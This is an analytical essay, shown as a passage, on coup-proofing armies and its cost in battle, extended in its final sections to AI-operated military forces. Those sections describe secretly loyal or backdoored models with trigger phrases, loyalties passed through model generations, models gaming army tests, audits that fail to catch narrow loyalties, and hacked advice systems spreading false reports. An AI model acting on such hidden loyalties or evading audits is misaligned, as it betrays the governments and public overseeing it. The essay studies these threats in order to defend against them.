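A single army scores 1, and two equal armies score 2. An army with 80 per cent of the troops and a guard with 20 per cent together score 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.5.

Research has found that the more heavily the attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more attackers died for each defender killed. How much a force is coup-proofed compared with its enemy matters as much as the absolute level. Iran and Iraq both fought their war with divided forces, so division hurt each of them less than it would have against a unified army. A ruler who knows that his enemy has also coup-proofed can take more precautions against his own generals for the same disadvantage in battle.

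Powell's evidence is less direct. Rulers sometimes start a foreign quarrel to distract people at home who might overthrow them, and he reasoned that a ruler with a divided army should have less need to do this and be less able to. He took pairs of states that might plausibly have fought and recorded, for each year, whether one had at least threatened force against the other. Among states at high risk of a coup, those with few effective forces had a 1.1 per cent chance of starting a dispute with a given opponent in a given year, and those with many had a 0.32 per cent chance. That is a fall of about 71 per cent, although his text says over 80. On a second measure of division, which compares the size of paramilitary and regular forces, the chance fell by half, from 2.2 to 1.1 per cent.

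This is indirect evidence about fighting power. These rulers may have avoided quarrels because their armies were too weak to win them, or because their counterweights already made them feel safe. We can't tell from his numbers which explanation is right.

Powell relies on cases to show the weakness itself. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire, accumulated at least nine special units and security organisations, several with the same duties. Communication between the services was so bad that the air force accidentally bombed Zairean ground troops shortly before a war in the province of Shaba. During that war, Mobutu refused to let the forces that protected him leave the capital. Libya's Muammar Qaddafi kept rotating his commanders frequently and without warning during his war with Chad, and his troops never managed a tactical counterattack against the Chadian army. These cases fit the theory well,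 but both rulers also purged officers, promoted them for loyalty or rotated them, so the cases can't show how much division alone would have weakened their armies.

### Wars won and lost

Narang and Talmadge asked thirteen questions about each state at war. Some were about coups, and others asked whether an intelligence service watched the army, whether soldiers had put down dissent in the previous five years, or whether ministers and officers met regularly. States that engaged in coup-proofing, or whose armies had a large role inside the country, were substantially less likely to win, even after the researchers controlled for regime type and material strength.

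*Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the article, gives the sizes of some of these effects. Armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose as armies that did not. Armies that had a significant role in domestic administration lost nearly three times as often as the rest.

According to the same summary, every army that excluded officers in this way lost within six months. Iraq seems to contradict this, since it promoted officers for loyalty and did not lose its eight-year war with Iran. The category may cover only armies that shut out whole ethnic or political groups. The finding may also rest on few cases, as patterns without exceptions often do.

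Paramilitary forces and heavily armed police had no significant effect on who won, and neither did ideological training. The first result seems to conflict with Pilster and Böhmelt, who found that coup-proofed armies lost more men, but both could be right. An army can lose more soldiers than it should and still win through numbers, and a paramilitary force that spends the war guarding the capital does not hinder the troops at the front. Still, dividing the forces is the precaution most like running different AI models in different units, and the evidence that it makes a state lose wars is much weaker than the evidence that choosing officers for loyalty does.

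### What the measures miss

Counting coups is a flawed way to measure relations between an army and its rulers, because the regimes that coup-proof most successfully look the healthiest. Narang and Talmadge illustrate this with the Gulf War of 1991. Neither the United States nor Iraq had had a recent coup, so by this measure their armies were on equally good terms with their rulers. But the United States had no coups because its officers accept that they should not intervene in politics, while Iraq had none because Saddam had purged anyone who might have led one.

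This probably makes the 49 per cent figure too low as an estimate for coup-proofing, because some heavily restricted armies are in the group without coups and lower its performance. A coup can also harm an army directly, since the new rulers may purge their rivals and take up posts in government. The 49 per cent includes that damage, which a ruler whose precautions work would avoid. The thirteen questions were meant to get around this problem, and of the four studies, Narang and Talmadge's handles it best.

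A count of forces has a different weakness, because it leaves out whether the forces can communicate with each other. A marine corps that trains with the army every year raises the count as much as a palace guard of the same size that reports only to the president. In Iraq, the Republican Guard's expansion during the war with Iran probably raised the country's effective number of forces in the same years that Saddam loosened his control over the Guard and it began to win. Judged by the count alone, Iraq would seem to have fought better because Saddam coup-proofed more. Pilster and Böhmelt and Powell use the same measure, so this weakness affects their results equally.

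The casualty figures are also unreliable. In 1984, military historians checked 159 entries from eight randomly chosen battles in the US Army's list, and judged 67 per cent wrong and another 18 per cent questionable. The Army corrected the list twice. Biddle and Long then removed battles that appeared more than once, checked 33 entries against official histories, and found six off by at least 20 per cent. They argue that the remaining errors are unrelated to coups or anything else they measured, and that random errors are more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one.

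The second half of that argument is sound, but there is reason to doubt the first. If commanders who fear their rulers tend to hide losses, as Saddam's did, the errors are related to coups and make coup-prone armies look better than they were. The true cost would then be higher than the estimate.

### Whether coup-proofing causes the losses

Soldiers may turn on a government because it has sent them into a war they are losing. In Mali, complaints that the government was not committed to fighting the rebels led to a mutiny, and Powell (2017) notes that the 2012 coup grew out of President Amadou Toumani Touré's attempt to calm it. In Gambia, the officers who took power in 1994 did so partly because of grievances about an intervention in Liberia. The government had sent them there without proper training or equipment and refused to bring home the dead, whose families received less than $50 each.

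Biddle and Long count only coups from the five years before a war, so defeat in that war cannot have caused them. But twenty years of neglecting an army could still lead to both a coup and a later defeat. Poverty could too, because coups are more common in poor countries, which also tend to have older weapons and fewer spare parts. The regression includes schooling, which captures some of this, but leaves out national income. The list of battles records how many tanks each side had, but not how good they were. Some of the 490 extra casualties may therefore be due to bad tanks. Narang and Talmadge handle this better because they account for material strength.

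Disloyalty is harder to rule out than poverty as a cause of poor fighting. Sudduth notes that the leaders who take these precautions are mainly those who see a high risk of a coup. Their officers may already be split into factions that distrust each other, and such an army could fight badly even if the ruler left it alone. None of the four studies can fully separate the harm done by the ruler's precautions from the harm done by the quarrels that prompted them. Iraq's recovery after 1986 is better evidence on this point, because Saddam changed the rules for an army he still had good reason to distrust.

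That recovery also reveals a problem of timing, because a score from before the war will be out of date if rulers relax their precautions once they expect or face a serious war. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) found that the risk of a coup falls when a war between states drags on, and argues that a long war closes off many of the ways plotters organise. A ruler who survives the first year therefore has both a reason and an opportunity to loosen his control of the army, while a ruler in a short war has neither. This could explain some of the quick defeats in Narang and Talmadge's data, because an army that collapses in five months has no time to reform.

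Rulers also choose some of their wars, which can bias estimates of the cost in either direction. If Powell is right that heavily coup-proofed states start fewer disputes, then some of the weakest armies never appear in the data on battles, and the cost looks smaller than it is. But Sudduth reports research suggesting that leaders of coup-proofed regimes suffer few consequences at home when they lose a war. They can therefore risk wars that more vulnerable leaders would avoid, and they will lose more of them however well their soldiers fight, which makes the cost look larger than it is. This second bias matters most for studies that count victories. It affects casualty ratios less, because an army can lose a hopeless war and still inflict more casualties than it suffers.

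Finally, there are few wars between states, so a study of several kinds of interference soon has only a few examples of each. Studying battles gives more observations, since one war can contain dozens, but every battle between the same two countries in the same war has the same coup score. The 223 battles therefore contain far fewer than 223 independent comparisons, and unless the standard errors allow for this, the range of 1,060 to 2,090 casualties is too narrow. Powell adjusts his standard errors for repeated pairs of states, but he studies how disputes begin.

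Comparing troops within one army avoids some of these difficulties, because the troops share a ruler, a level of wealth and a history of coups. One way to divide them is by distance from the capital. *Capital gains* (2026), an article in Conflict Management and Peace Science, starts from the idea that government troops become less effective the farther they are from the capital. Its main argument is that the effect of distance changes as the ruler relies more on counterbalancing.

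Coup-proofing could make the penalty for distance larger or smaller. A ruler who counterbalances tends to keep his best-equipped forces near the palace, as Mobutu did, which leaves poorer troops to hold the border and makes the penalty larger. But some rulers free distant units from restrictions, as South Vietnam's did with the 1st Division. If many do, the restrictions do most harm close to the capital and the penalty shrinks. In either case, a single national figure such as 49 per cent averages over large differences within an army.

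Distance itself hampers an army by lengthening its supply lines and putting it on unfamiliar ground. To isolate the effect of counterbalancing, a researcher has to compare how much distance hurts heavily divided armies with how much it hurts unified ones. Those armies mostly belong to different countries, so poverty and disloyalty could still account for part of the difference.

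## Whether protection against coups has to cost fighting power

The casualty ratios and lost wars show what coup-proofing did on average to armies whose rulers usually took several precautions at once. They don't settle whether a ruler could pick precautions that protect him as well and cost less. Many scholars doubt it, for reasons that fit in three lines:

1. An army strong enough to defend the state is strong enough to seize it.
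2. Whatever keeps soldiers from plotting together also keeps them from fighting together.
3. A ruler can therefore protect himself from his army only by weakening it.

An army strong enough to defend a state is also strong enough to overthrow its government, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Machiavelli saw it in mercenary captains, since a capable one would turn on his prince and an incapable one would lose the prince's wars. But a ruler need not give up fighting power to prevent coups if strong armies have their own reasons to stay loyal, or if some protections against plotters leave soldiers free to fight together. Researchers have argued for both.

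### How a strong enemy keeps generals loyal

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) points out that a general who seizes power also inherits the ruler's enemies. Syria went through at least eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970, and its conflict with Israel outlasted all of them. The presidency is not worth much to a general who expects to lose the next war.

McMahon and Slantchev model this as a game. A ruler decides how strong to make the army, and its general decides whether to attempt a coup. A foreign state or rebels then attack, and whoever holds power has to fight them. The army's strength, S, is its troops and weapons multiplied by the general's competence. It beats an enemy of strength T with probability S/(S + T). The ruler's own guards have strength 1, so a coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1).

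Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, serving the ruler is worth a smaller amount b, and losing any fight is worth 0. A coup attempt also costs him c, whatever happens. If he stays loyal, he can expect

b × S/(S + T)

If he attempts a coup, he has to win twice, and can expect

S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c

Loyalty is at least as good as a coup when

T ≥ (S/c) × [S/(S + 1) − (b + c)]

For their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25 and c at 0.30. An army of strength 4 would beat the guards 80 per cent of the time. If the enemy has strength 1, the army's general gets 0.20 from loyalty and 0.34 from a coup, so he attempts the coup. If the enemy has strength 4, he gets 0.125 from loyalty and 0.10 from a coup, so he stays loyal. By the formula, he switches from one to the other at an enemy strength of about 3.3.

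A ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can make the same calculation, and will never give the general enough strength to make a coup worthwhile. No coups happen in this version of the game, but the army may be too weak. The graphs also assume that the general is sixteen times as competent as the ruler. In that case, a ruler facing an enemy of strength 1 would like an army of strength 3, after allowing for what troops cost, but can trust the general with only about 2.2. This lowers the chance of beating the enemy from 75 to 69 per cent. Against an enemy of strength 4, the ruler wants an army of strength 4 and can safely have it. So rulers with middling enemies still face part of the old dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev put Muammar Qaddafi in this group for most of his 42 years in power.

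They blame actual coups on uncertainty. Generals usually know more about the enemy than the ruler does, and a general who wants a bigger army has reason to exaggerate, so the ruler can't simply ask. Suppose that the enemy's strength is either 1 or 4 and only the general knows which. The ruler can arm for the weak enemy or the strong one, with these results in the example:

| | Enemy turns out weak (1) | Enemy turns out strong (4) |
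|---|---|---|
| **Army of strength 2.2** | General stays loyal, ruler survives 69% of the time | General stays loyal, ruler survives 35% of the time |
| **Army of strength 4** | General attempts a coup, ruler survives 4% of the time | General stays loyal, ruler survives 50% of the time |

The 4 per cent is so low because the guards stop only one coup in five, and even when they succeed, the ruler has to lead the army against the enemy without a competent general. With these numbers, and counting the cost of troops, the ruler should arm for the strong enemy only if about 96 per cent sure that it is coming. Even then, the ruler would make the army slightly weaker than 4 as a hedge. Most rulers would not arm for the strong enemy, and would be badly unprepared if it came.

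Talmadge and Piplani find that coups become less likely as a war drags on. The game fits this finding, because a long war leaves little doubt about the enemy. But Talmadge and Piplani attribute the pattern to the plotters' lack of opportunity, and the pattern alone is consistent with both explanations. McMahon and Slantchev also mention Mali, where the Tuareg rebellion continued after the 2012 coup. Mali shows that an enemy can outlast a coup, but it fits the rest of their argument poorly, because the officers struck in the middle of the rebellion.

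McMahon and Slantchev also assume that the general must fight whoever attacks. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, objects that an army can be disloyal without staging a coup, by refusing to fight an uprising or a rebellion. A general who expects to keep his job under the rebels has much less to fear from a strong enemy, so the loyalty that McMahon and Slantchev describe probably holds best against foreign invaders who would remove the whole officer corps.

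### Loyal officers and competent ones

If McMahon and Slantchev are right, rulers should not promote bad officers to protect themselves from coups. A ruler can make an army less dangerous by appointing an incompetent general or by giving a good one fewer tanks. The good general costs no more and will not waste the tanks, so the ruler should always appoint the best general available and adjust the number of tanks.

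McMahon and Slantchev test this on Iraq, where Talmadge believes that Saddam Hussein turned against his winning commanders once he no longer feared Iran. They traced the 27 men other than Saddam who held the top military posts in 1987 or 1988. By 1990 or 1991, eleven still had the same post, eight had been promoted, two had died and two had retired. McMahon and Slantchev could not trace the other four. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 19 of the 25 who were still alive.

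This weakens Talmadge's argument but doesn't refute it, because the count covers only the very top and would miss a purge of division commanders. A ruler who fears popular generals may also need to remove only two or three of them. McMahon and Slantchev also have to explain why Saddam chose so many bad commanders before the war. They say he mistakenly believed that a good party member would make a good officer. That may be true of Saddam, but it doesn't explain the choices of South Vietnam's President Thieu, who by General Don's account kept good men out of leading posts because they were good.

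Their argument about privileged groups is more convincing. An officer whose family does well under the regime has less to gain from a coup (a higher b), so the ruler can trust him with a stronger army. Syria gave its advanced T-72 tanks first to units under Alawite commanders, some of them members of the Assad family. Recruiting from a favoured group can therefore add to fighting power, as long as the group contains enough capable people. Syria's Alawites were too few to fill a large army, which limits this approach.

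Raising c, the cost of a coup attempt, has a similar effect. If c goes from 0.30 to 0.40 in the example, the ruler facing the weak enemy can safely have the full army of strength 3 instead of 2.2. So a precaution that raises c without hampering the army would let a ruler build a stronger one. McMahon and Slantchev don't say which precautions do this, because they treat coup-proofing as something the ruler has already done. They do note that making it hard for commanders to coordinate might weaken the state's defence.

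### Why counterweights defeat coups

A counterweight could stop a coup in two ways. It could make a plot harder to organise, because officers of a single army can meet often without arousing suspicion, while the heads of rival forces rarely meet. Plotters in a divided force may have to announce the coup first and hope that the others join. Or the counterweight could give some soldiers a reason to fight the plotters. A new ruler has good reason to disband the old ruler's palace guard, since the old ruler might use it to return to power. The plotters can promise to leave the guard alone, but nobody can hold them to that once they are in power, so the guards have their jobs, and perhaps their lives, to defend.

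De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, examined which of these matters more, using new data on the security forces of many countries over time and a close study of sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. Attempts were less likely to succeed where the ruler had counterbalanced the army, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist. Barriers to coordination between the forces mattered much less. Her later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), describes some of the cases at length, including attempts against Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, King Hassan II in Morocco and Manuel Noriega in Panama.

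According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin found only weak correlations between military strength and either counterbalancing or the success of coups, which gives little support to the suspicion that rulers with counterweights had weaker armies.

The sixteen cases can also mislead because all of them are coups that somebody attempted. If two colonels give up because neither dares to approach the other, there is no attempt to study. Barriers may mainly stop plots at that early stage, and the cases would not show it. De Bruin's statistics partly address this problem. If the barriers that come with counterbalancing deter many plotters, states with counterweights should have fewer coup attempts, and she found that they don't. This is not settled, because the earlier research that Sudduth reviewed did link large paramilitary forces to fewer attempts.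 A counterweight also angers the regular army, which could prompt other attempts and so hide a real deterrent effect.

The army's anger is clearest just after a ruler sets up a new force, when De Bruin found that the odds of a coup attempt rise for the following year. The army sees a rival taking its money and status, and may prefer to act before the rival is ready to fight. New popular militias and new intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts in the next year, while new presidential guards and militarised police showed no significant link. Her case studies only partly fit this pattern. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power. Modibo Keita in Mali was overthrown despite his militia, but Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana was also overthrown despite his presidential guard, one of the apparently safe kinds of force.

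De Bruin also admits that she can't rule out the reverse explanation, that rulers create counterweights because they already expect a coup. *Coup risk coup proofing strategy and leader survival* (2017) gives some reason to doubt it. Contrary to the pattern in Sudduth's review, it found that leaders do less coup-proofing as the risk of a coup rises, because the army can deter them by threatening one. If so, rulers add counterweights when they feel fairly safe, and the counterweights are more likely to be the cause of the trouble that follows.

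The reviewer of De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) had similar doubts, from earlier research, about whether counterbalancing prevents coups. The reviewer also wanted to see whether De Bruin's result on coup success holds under other measures of counterbalancing.

Casualty ratios against foreign armies also leave out the harm done when soldiers resist a coup by shooting at other soldiers of the same state. De Bruin found that coup attempts rarely lead to civil war, but that armed counterweights make it more likely. She compares two attempts in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless coup in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war.

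### Resistance without barriers

The restrictions on training and communication that Talmadge describes hurt an army in battle by keeping its units apart. If counterweights protect a ruler mainly because some soldiers will refuse to join a coup, he may not need to keep the units apart.

The two battalions from the start show why. Both commanders stood to gain 5 from a successful coup and nothing from staying in barracks, and only doubt about whether the other would join held them back. One honest telephone call would remove that doubt, so the ruler has to keep them from talking. Suppose instead that B commands a palace guard that the new ruler would disband, so that a successful coup is worth −5 to him. B then stays in barracks whatever he expects A to do, even if the two talk every day and practise attacks together all summer. A knows this and stays in barracks too.

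The artillery has to know when the infantry will reach the village and be willing to fire on time, but its officers don't have to share the infantry's politics. So a ruler could give the forces the same radios, have them train together and put a single commander over each battle, while keeping their recruitment, pay, promotion and political allegiance separate. At Ap Bac, Colonel Dam needed the authority to move the armoured carriers for a day, but not to appoint their officers. The same separation would be useful to a government that ran its units with AI models.

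None of the large studies of battles and wars distinguishes divided forces that can talk to each other from those that can't. Iraq after 1986 comes closest to a direct test, because Saddam relaxed the limits on communication but kept the separate chains of command, and his army did not overthrow him. But on McMahon and Slantchev's account, the threat from Iran was enough to keep his generals loyal anyway, so this case can't show that the separate chains protected him.

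De Bruin studied barriers between rival forces, not the rules that stop officers within one army from meeting or training together, so we can infer little from her result about what would happen if a ruler lifted those rules.

### Forces that can talk can also collude

Officers who are free to discuss artillery may also discuss politics. De Bruin herself observes that where plotters can coordinate extensively beforehand, "the coup can be accomplished without visible movements of troops at all"; the plotters announce that they have taken power.

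In the example, A could offer B the defence ministry and promise to keep the guard. Suppose B is sure A will move, and the coup is worth 5 to him if A keeps the promise and −5 if A breaks it. B should join if he thinks A is more likely than not to keep it. Open communication lets A make the offer, but the offer is not enough, since B knows that A, once in power, would have good reason to get rid of an independent armed force nearby.

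A long history together could make B believe it. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, study regimes that began as rebellions, which tend to last very long. They argue that rebel leaders had to hand real control to their commanders to win battles, and that after victory the former comrades could trust each other's promises to share power because of what they had been through. Forces that train and fight side by side for years are likely to build the same trust, which helps the ruler if he is one of the comrades but works against him if it is only between A and B.

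A ruler can only partly separate the contact that helps an army fight from the contact that helps officers plot a coup. Messages about targets and timing carry little risk, and a ruler can listen in on a radio channel more easily than on a dinner between two colonels. Years of shared service carry more risk, but they also build the trust that lets infantry follow close behind their own side's shellfire. A careful ruler could probably allow most of the messages but would have to limit shared service. He would lose some fighting power, though much less than if he banned both.

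### Control without a divided army

Counterweights are only one way to keep an army obedient. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2020 that some regimes have kept control of their armies without losing fighting power.

North Vietnam, whose political officers left combat decisions to the military commander, is probably the clearest such case among the armies described so far. Political officers also seem to protect a regime. *Don't turn around, der Kommissar's in town*, a study of authoritarian regimes, describes them as very powerful tools for coup-proofing but not especially effective against coups already in progress. That is nearly the reverse of De Bruin's result for counterweights, which help defeat coups but don't reduce the number of attempts. A political officer in each battalion can detect a plot early, but he has no forces of his own to stop a coup once it starts.

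Political officers do reduce fighting power in some armies. Saddam withdrew many of his when he wanted the Republican Guard to fight better, so their effect depends largely on whether they can overrule the commander. North Vietnam also had an advantage that most rulers can't get by appointing political officers. Its party had come to power through a long war that its leaders and commanders fought together, much as Meng and Paine describe.

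### Allies and unconventional weapons

Some rulers accept a weaker army and make up for it in other ways. Brown, Fariss and McMahon (2016), in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, argue that leaders who have coup-proofed gain less fighting power from extra military spending, so they look for allies or pursue chemical, biological or nuclear weapons when a foreign enemy threatens. Global data from 1970 to 2001 supported both predictions.

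These substitutes seem sensible for a ruler who fears a coup, but they cover only some dangers. An ally's army is not in his capital, and a few trusted men can guard a small stock of nuclear or chemical weapons without any skill in combined arms. A nuclear weapon may deter an invasion, but it can't clear a village of guerrillas, and Iraq's chemical weapons did not break its deadlock with Iran. An ally may also lose interest or want a say in how the country is run.

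The two articles that McMahon co-wrote seem to conflict. Brown and colleagues list promotion for loyalty rather than merit as a common practice that weakens armies, but McMahon and Slantchev argue that a sensible ruler never needs it. Both could be right if rulers often choose badly, as Saddam may have done.

McMahon and Slantchev's game also suggests that a good alliance can raise the risk of a coup. The general commanding the army of strength 4 stayed loyal because he feared the enemy. If an ally reduced that enemy's strength from 4 to 1, the general would have little left to fear and would attempt a coup. To prevent this, the ruler would have to cut the army to about 2.2 before the alliance took effect, and would then depend even more on the ally.

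## What it means to divide an AI-operated force

A government that ran its units with AI models could divide them in ways that Saddam Hussein could not, because it would choose a model for each unit as well as a commanding officer. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar proposed in an April 2025 Forethought report that governments buy military AI from several independent providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A state could adopt either rule alone, because the first is about who builds the systems and the second is about who gives them orders.

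### How one person could take over

Mature democracies rarely have military coups. Forethought argues that this is because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An AI-operated force would not have this loyalty unless someone trained the AI to have it.

The simplest way to misuse an AI-operated force is to give it an unlawful order. Today's military AI systems follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for whether those instructions are legal. If a state removes the operators and the systems still obey, whoever is at the top of the chain of command can order a coup. The state could train its models to refuse unlawful orders, but it would have to decide what they should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. A plotter could also use a capable AI adviser to search for a legal argument that the models accept,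 perhaps a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

Someone outside the chain of command, most likely the head of the company that built the model, could instead use a secret loyalty built into it. A skilled hacker could break into units that somebody else commands, switch some off and direct the rest. A plotter might also leave the state's forces alone and have AI systems design and build new weapons in secret, with no workers who might talk. Dividing the state's force would not prevent this, so the proposal mainly addresses orders, secret loyalties and hacking.

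Someone plotting a coup may need only a small part of the force. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson said on the podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that 10 per cent of an AI-operated force would be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

### Secret loyalty and the single provider

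A secretly loyal model's principal is the person it secretly serves. Kwon and colleagues report in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that simple secret loyalties are already possible in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They also mention a widely used model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behavior falls far short of a coup and may not have been deliberate.

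Secret loyalties differ in what triggers them and in what the model then does, as Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* explains. In the narrowest kind, a particular signal causes one fixed action. For example, a drone might stop responding to its commander when it receives a certain phrase. In the broadest kind, the model judges for itself when and how to help its principal.

The head of a company could compromise a military model indirectly. If AI systems had replaced most of his engineers and obeyed him alone, he could tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass that loyalty on to the next, until one designed software for the army. The army might test the software thoroughly, but the models that designed it would have worked hard to make it pass.

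If the state buys all its AI from this company, every unit may have the flaw. The state may also be unable to find it, because a provider far ahead of its rivals could be the only organisation with the expertise to examine its own models. With two providers of similar ability, the state could have each one's models audit the other's, as Davidson suggested to Filan.

Such audits would still be difficult. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained a secret loyalty into a model, and methods that examine only a model's answers failed to detect it when the auditor did not know whom the model was loyal to. The methods did only modestly better when the auditor knew. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* says that audits of this kind could probably catch a secret loyalty today, though perhaps not once models become better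 at hiding things. The experiment is evidence against this, at least for narrow loyalties. An auditor who can also inspect the training data and the model's internal workings has a better chance, but the company has to grant that access.

Davidson himself doubts that a company head would find this easy. An outsider might find the loyalty years later by testing a stored copy of the model with methods that didn't exist when the company trained it. He also expects an automated army to contain hundreds of specialised AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment. He is unsure whether a company's general model could make all these systems loyal to one person while military contractors were checking the designs.

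A president faces neither obstacle, because he can openly insist that all military AI must obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson sees arguments on both sides about which danger is greater. The answer matters for the proposal, because buying from several companies does little to protect against a president if each company's model obeys him.

### Four things a state can divide

A force can be fragmented in at least four ways, and each hinders a different plotter.

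A state can run *different models* in different units. A secret loyalty in one model then doesn't affect units that run other models, and a trick that fools one model may not fool another. But one company may supply several of the models, and a dishonest head of that company could corrupt all of those.

Buying from *different providers* protects against him too, as long as the companies have separate staff, code and training data. But some units will then run a weaker model than the best available. The state also has to share its plans with more companies, and a foreign spy could tamper with a model at any of them. There may not be many companies to choose from. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, found that the US Defense Department increasingly directs its AI spending to a handful of technology firms.

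With *different chains of command*, different people give orders to different units. Davidson told Filan that military systems should report to many people rather than one. This is the only one of the four that directly hinders a commander who wants to seize power, and it works even if every unit runs the same model.

Units on *separate networks* cannot exchange data or share a control centre, so a hacker who breaks into one network cannot use it to reach another. Separate networks also limit the spread of false reports. Forethought imagines officers hacking the AI advice system that most of the military uses to tell everyone at once that their coup has broad support and has already succeeded. In Singh's account of human coups, plotters need a radio station to create that impression, whereas here it would come from a system that each officer consults every day.

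| What differs between units | Plotter it hinders | Plotter it does not hinder | Likely cost in battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Someone who has corrupted one model | A commander whom every model obeys | Units may misjudge what their neighbours will do |
| **Providers** | The head of one company, or an insider there | A commander whom every model obeys | Some units run a weaker model |
| **Chains of command** | A commander seizing power | The head of a company whose model runs in every chain | Nobody near the front can give orders to all the units in an attack |
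| **Networks** | A hacker, or a plotter spreading false reports | Someone whose secretly loyal model needs no signal | Warnings and requests arrive late or not at all |

The drawbacks in the last column are inferences, mostly from what similar divisions did to human armies. Forethought discusses the drawbacks of its recommendations only in general terms, as lost productivity, and does not estimate what an army would lose if its units ran different models.

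### How many units the plotter needs

Whether different models make a coup harder depends on what the loyal units do. Suppose a force has three battalions, and a plotter has a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of getting a secret loyalty into any one model, independently of the others. If all three battalions run the same model, he has a 5 per cent chance of controlling all of them. If they run three different models, his chances depend on how many battalions he needs.

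| Battalions the plotter needs | Chance with one model | Chance with three models |
|---|---|---|
| **All three** | 5% | 0.01% |
| **Any two** | 5% | 0.7% |
| **Any one** | 5% | 14% |

A plotter who has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding with each of three models has a 14 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one (1 − 0.95³). If one battalion is enough for a coup because the other two stay where they are, a mixed force therefore almost triples the danger.

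Mixing models protects a government only if the unaffected units will act against a coup, much as human counterweights defeat coups mainly because some soldiers resist. Davidson similarly says that a coup becomes much less certain if another company's models control half the military. But a model allowed to attack other units of its own army on its own judgement could start a battle in the capital over a false report. De Bruin found that armed counterweights make civil war more likely even when people command them. A cautious government would be tempted to have its models do nothing when in doubt, but then a plotter would need only one battalion.

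### Which human mechanisms carry over

Talmadge traced the weakness of coup-proofed armies to how they handle promotion, training, command and information. All four have counterparts in an AI-operated force, but some of the harm does not carry over.

A ruler who used to promote officers for their loyalty would now choose a model he trusts over a better one. He might prefer an older model that his engineers have studied for years, or one from a company whose owner depends on him. His units would then plan worse attacks, but they would not lose morale the way soldiers do when they think a commander will waste their lives. President Thieu's reason for holding back good officers would also disappear, because a model that wins battles gains no personal following among the troops.

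However, governments have a new reason to avoid the best model. Forethought expects more advanced models to be capable of subtler secret loyalties, so a government that can't check its strongest model for them has grounds for using a weaker one. It can correct a bad choice faster than Saddam could, because installing another model should take far less time than training a generation of officers.

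AI-operated units could do much of their joint training in simulation, without moving any tanks, so an exercise would no longer give plotters an excuse to approach the capital. Units that run different models would probably need more joint practice than copies of one model, but they might get less. A company may not want a rival's system to study its model through thousands of exercises, and a government worried that models could learn to collude might forbid joint training. The infantry's model would then have to learn how the artillery's model behaves during combat.

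Central control would cause less delay, because software could pass the infantry commander's request in the village attack through all eight steps in seconds. The delay would return if the state wanted a person to approve each move, and it may well want this because a human who can refuse is a protection against a coup. Moving commanders from post to post would also do less harm, because the state can swap one copy of a model for another without breaking any bond with the troops, although the new copy may lack what the old one had learned about the ground.

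In an AI-operated force, limits on communication between officers become limits on data between machines. Infantry cannot warn the artillery over a closed network, just as they could not if the secret police had forbidden them to talk. But a state can filter a network much more precisely than it can police conversations. It could let through only positions, targets and times, and record every message. Such a filter might do little harm in most attacks, but a message format written in peacetime may give units no way to report an unexpected obstacle, such as a flooded ditch.

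The false reports that misled Saddam should be less of a problem. A model has no career to protect and does not fear execution, so it has less reason than an Iraqi general to hide its losses. But a secretly loyal model might lie. Forethought warns that such a model could give misleading advice to its principal's opponents.

Duplicated command works the same way in an AI-operated force. If an AI model had driven the armoured carriers at Ap Bac, Colonel Dam would still have had no authority to move them.

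The statistics on human armies are hard to apply to AI-operated forces because the other mechanisms change. Pilster and Böhmelt's count of ground forces does not separate the effects of having different recruits, commanders, equipment and lines to the ruler. A state with AI-operated units could mix its models and keep one chain of command and one network. Human armies offer no close precedent for that combination. Pilster and Böhmelt's casualty ratios are a better guide to how much dividing command weakens an army than to how much mixing models would.

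### Two providers, one base model

Companies often build their models from existing ones. They may take a large model that another organisation has trained, called a base model, and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. A government could therefore contract with two providers whose models derive from the same base model. The force would still be mixed by definition, because the models' learned parameters differ.

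A divided force may still have a single secret loyalty. Forethought warns that many systems that look different could all derive from one secretly loyal model, designed to keep its loyalty through later fine-tuning. Suppose two providers build military models from the same base model. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the base model is secretly loyal, and an 80 per cent chance that the loyalty survives each provider's fine-tuning, the chance that both military models have it is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2 per cent. For two unrelated models with a 5 per cent chance each, it would be 0.25 per cent.

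The two contracts still protect against an insider at one provider who tampers with the fine-tuning, but not against whoever trained the base model. The same problem arises if both providers use a third company's AI to write their code, or if several arms manufacturers all design their weapons with the leading company's systems. A company with a large lead in hacking might even corrupt its rivals' models. A government that wants independent providers therefore has to trace where each one's data, code and tools come from.

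### One model, two chains of command

Suppose commanders A and B each direct a battalion, and both battalions run copies of the same model. A can't simply order B's battalion to join his coup, so this force is better protected against an ambitious commander than a force that mixes models under a single general.

The protection is weaker than it would be with human soldiers, because A can test justifications on his own copies until one works, and the same argument may then persuade B's copies to stand aside. The head of the company that made the model can also still reach both battalions.

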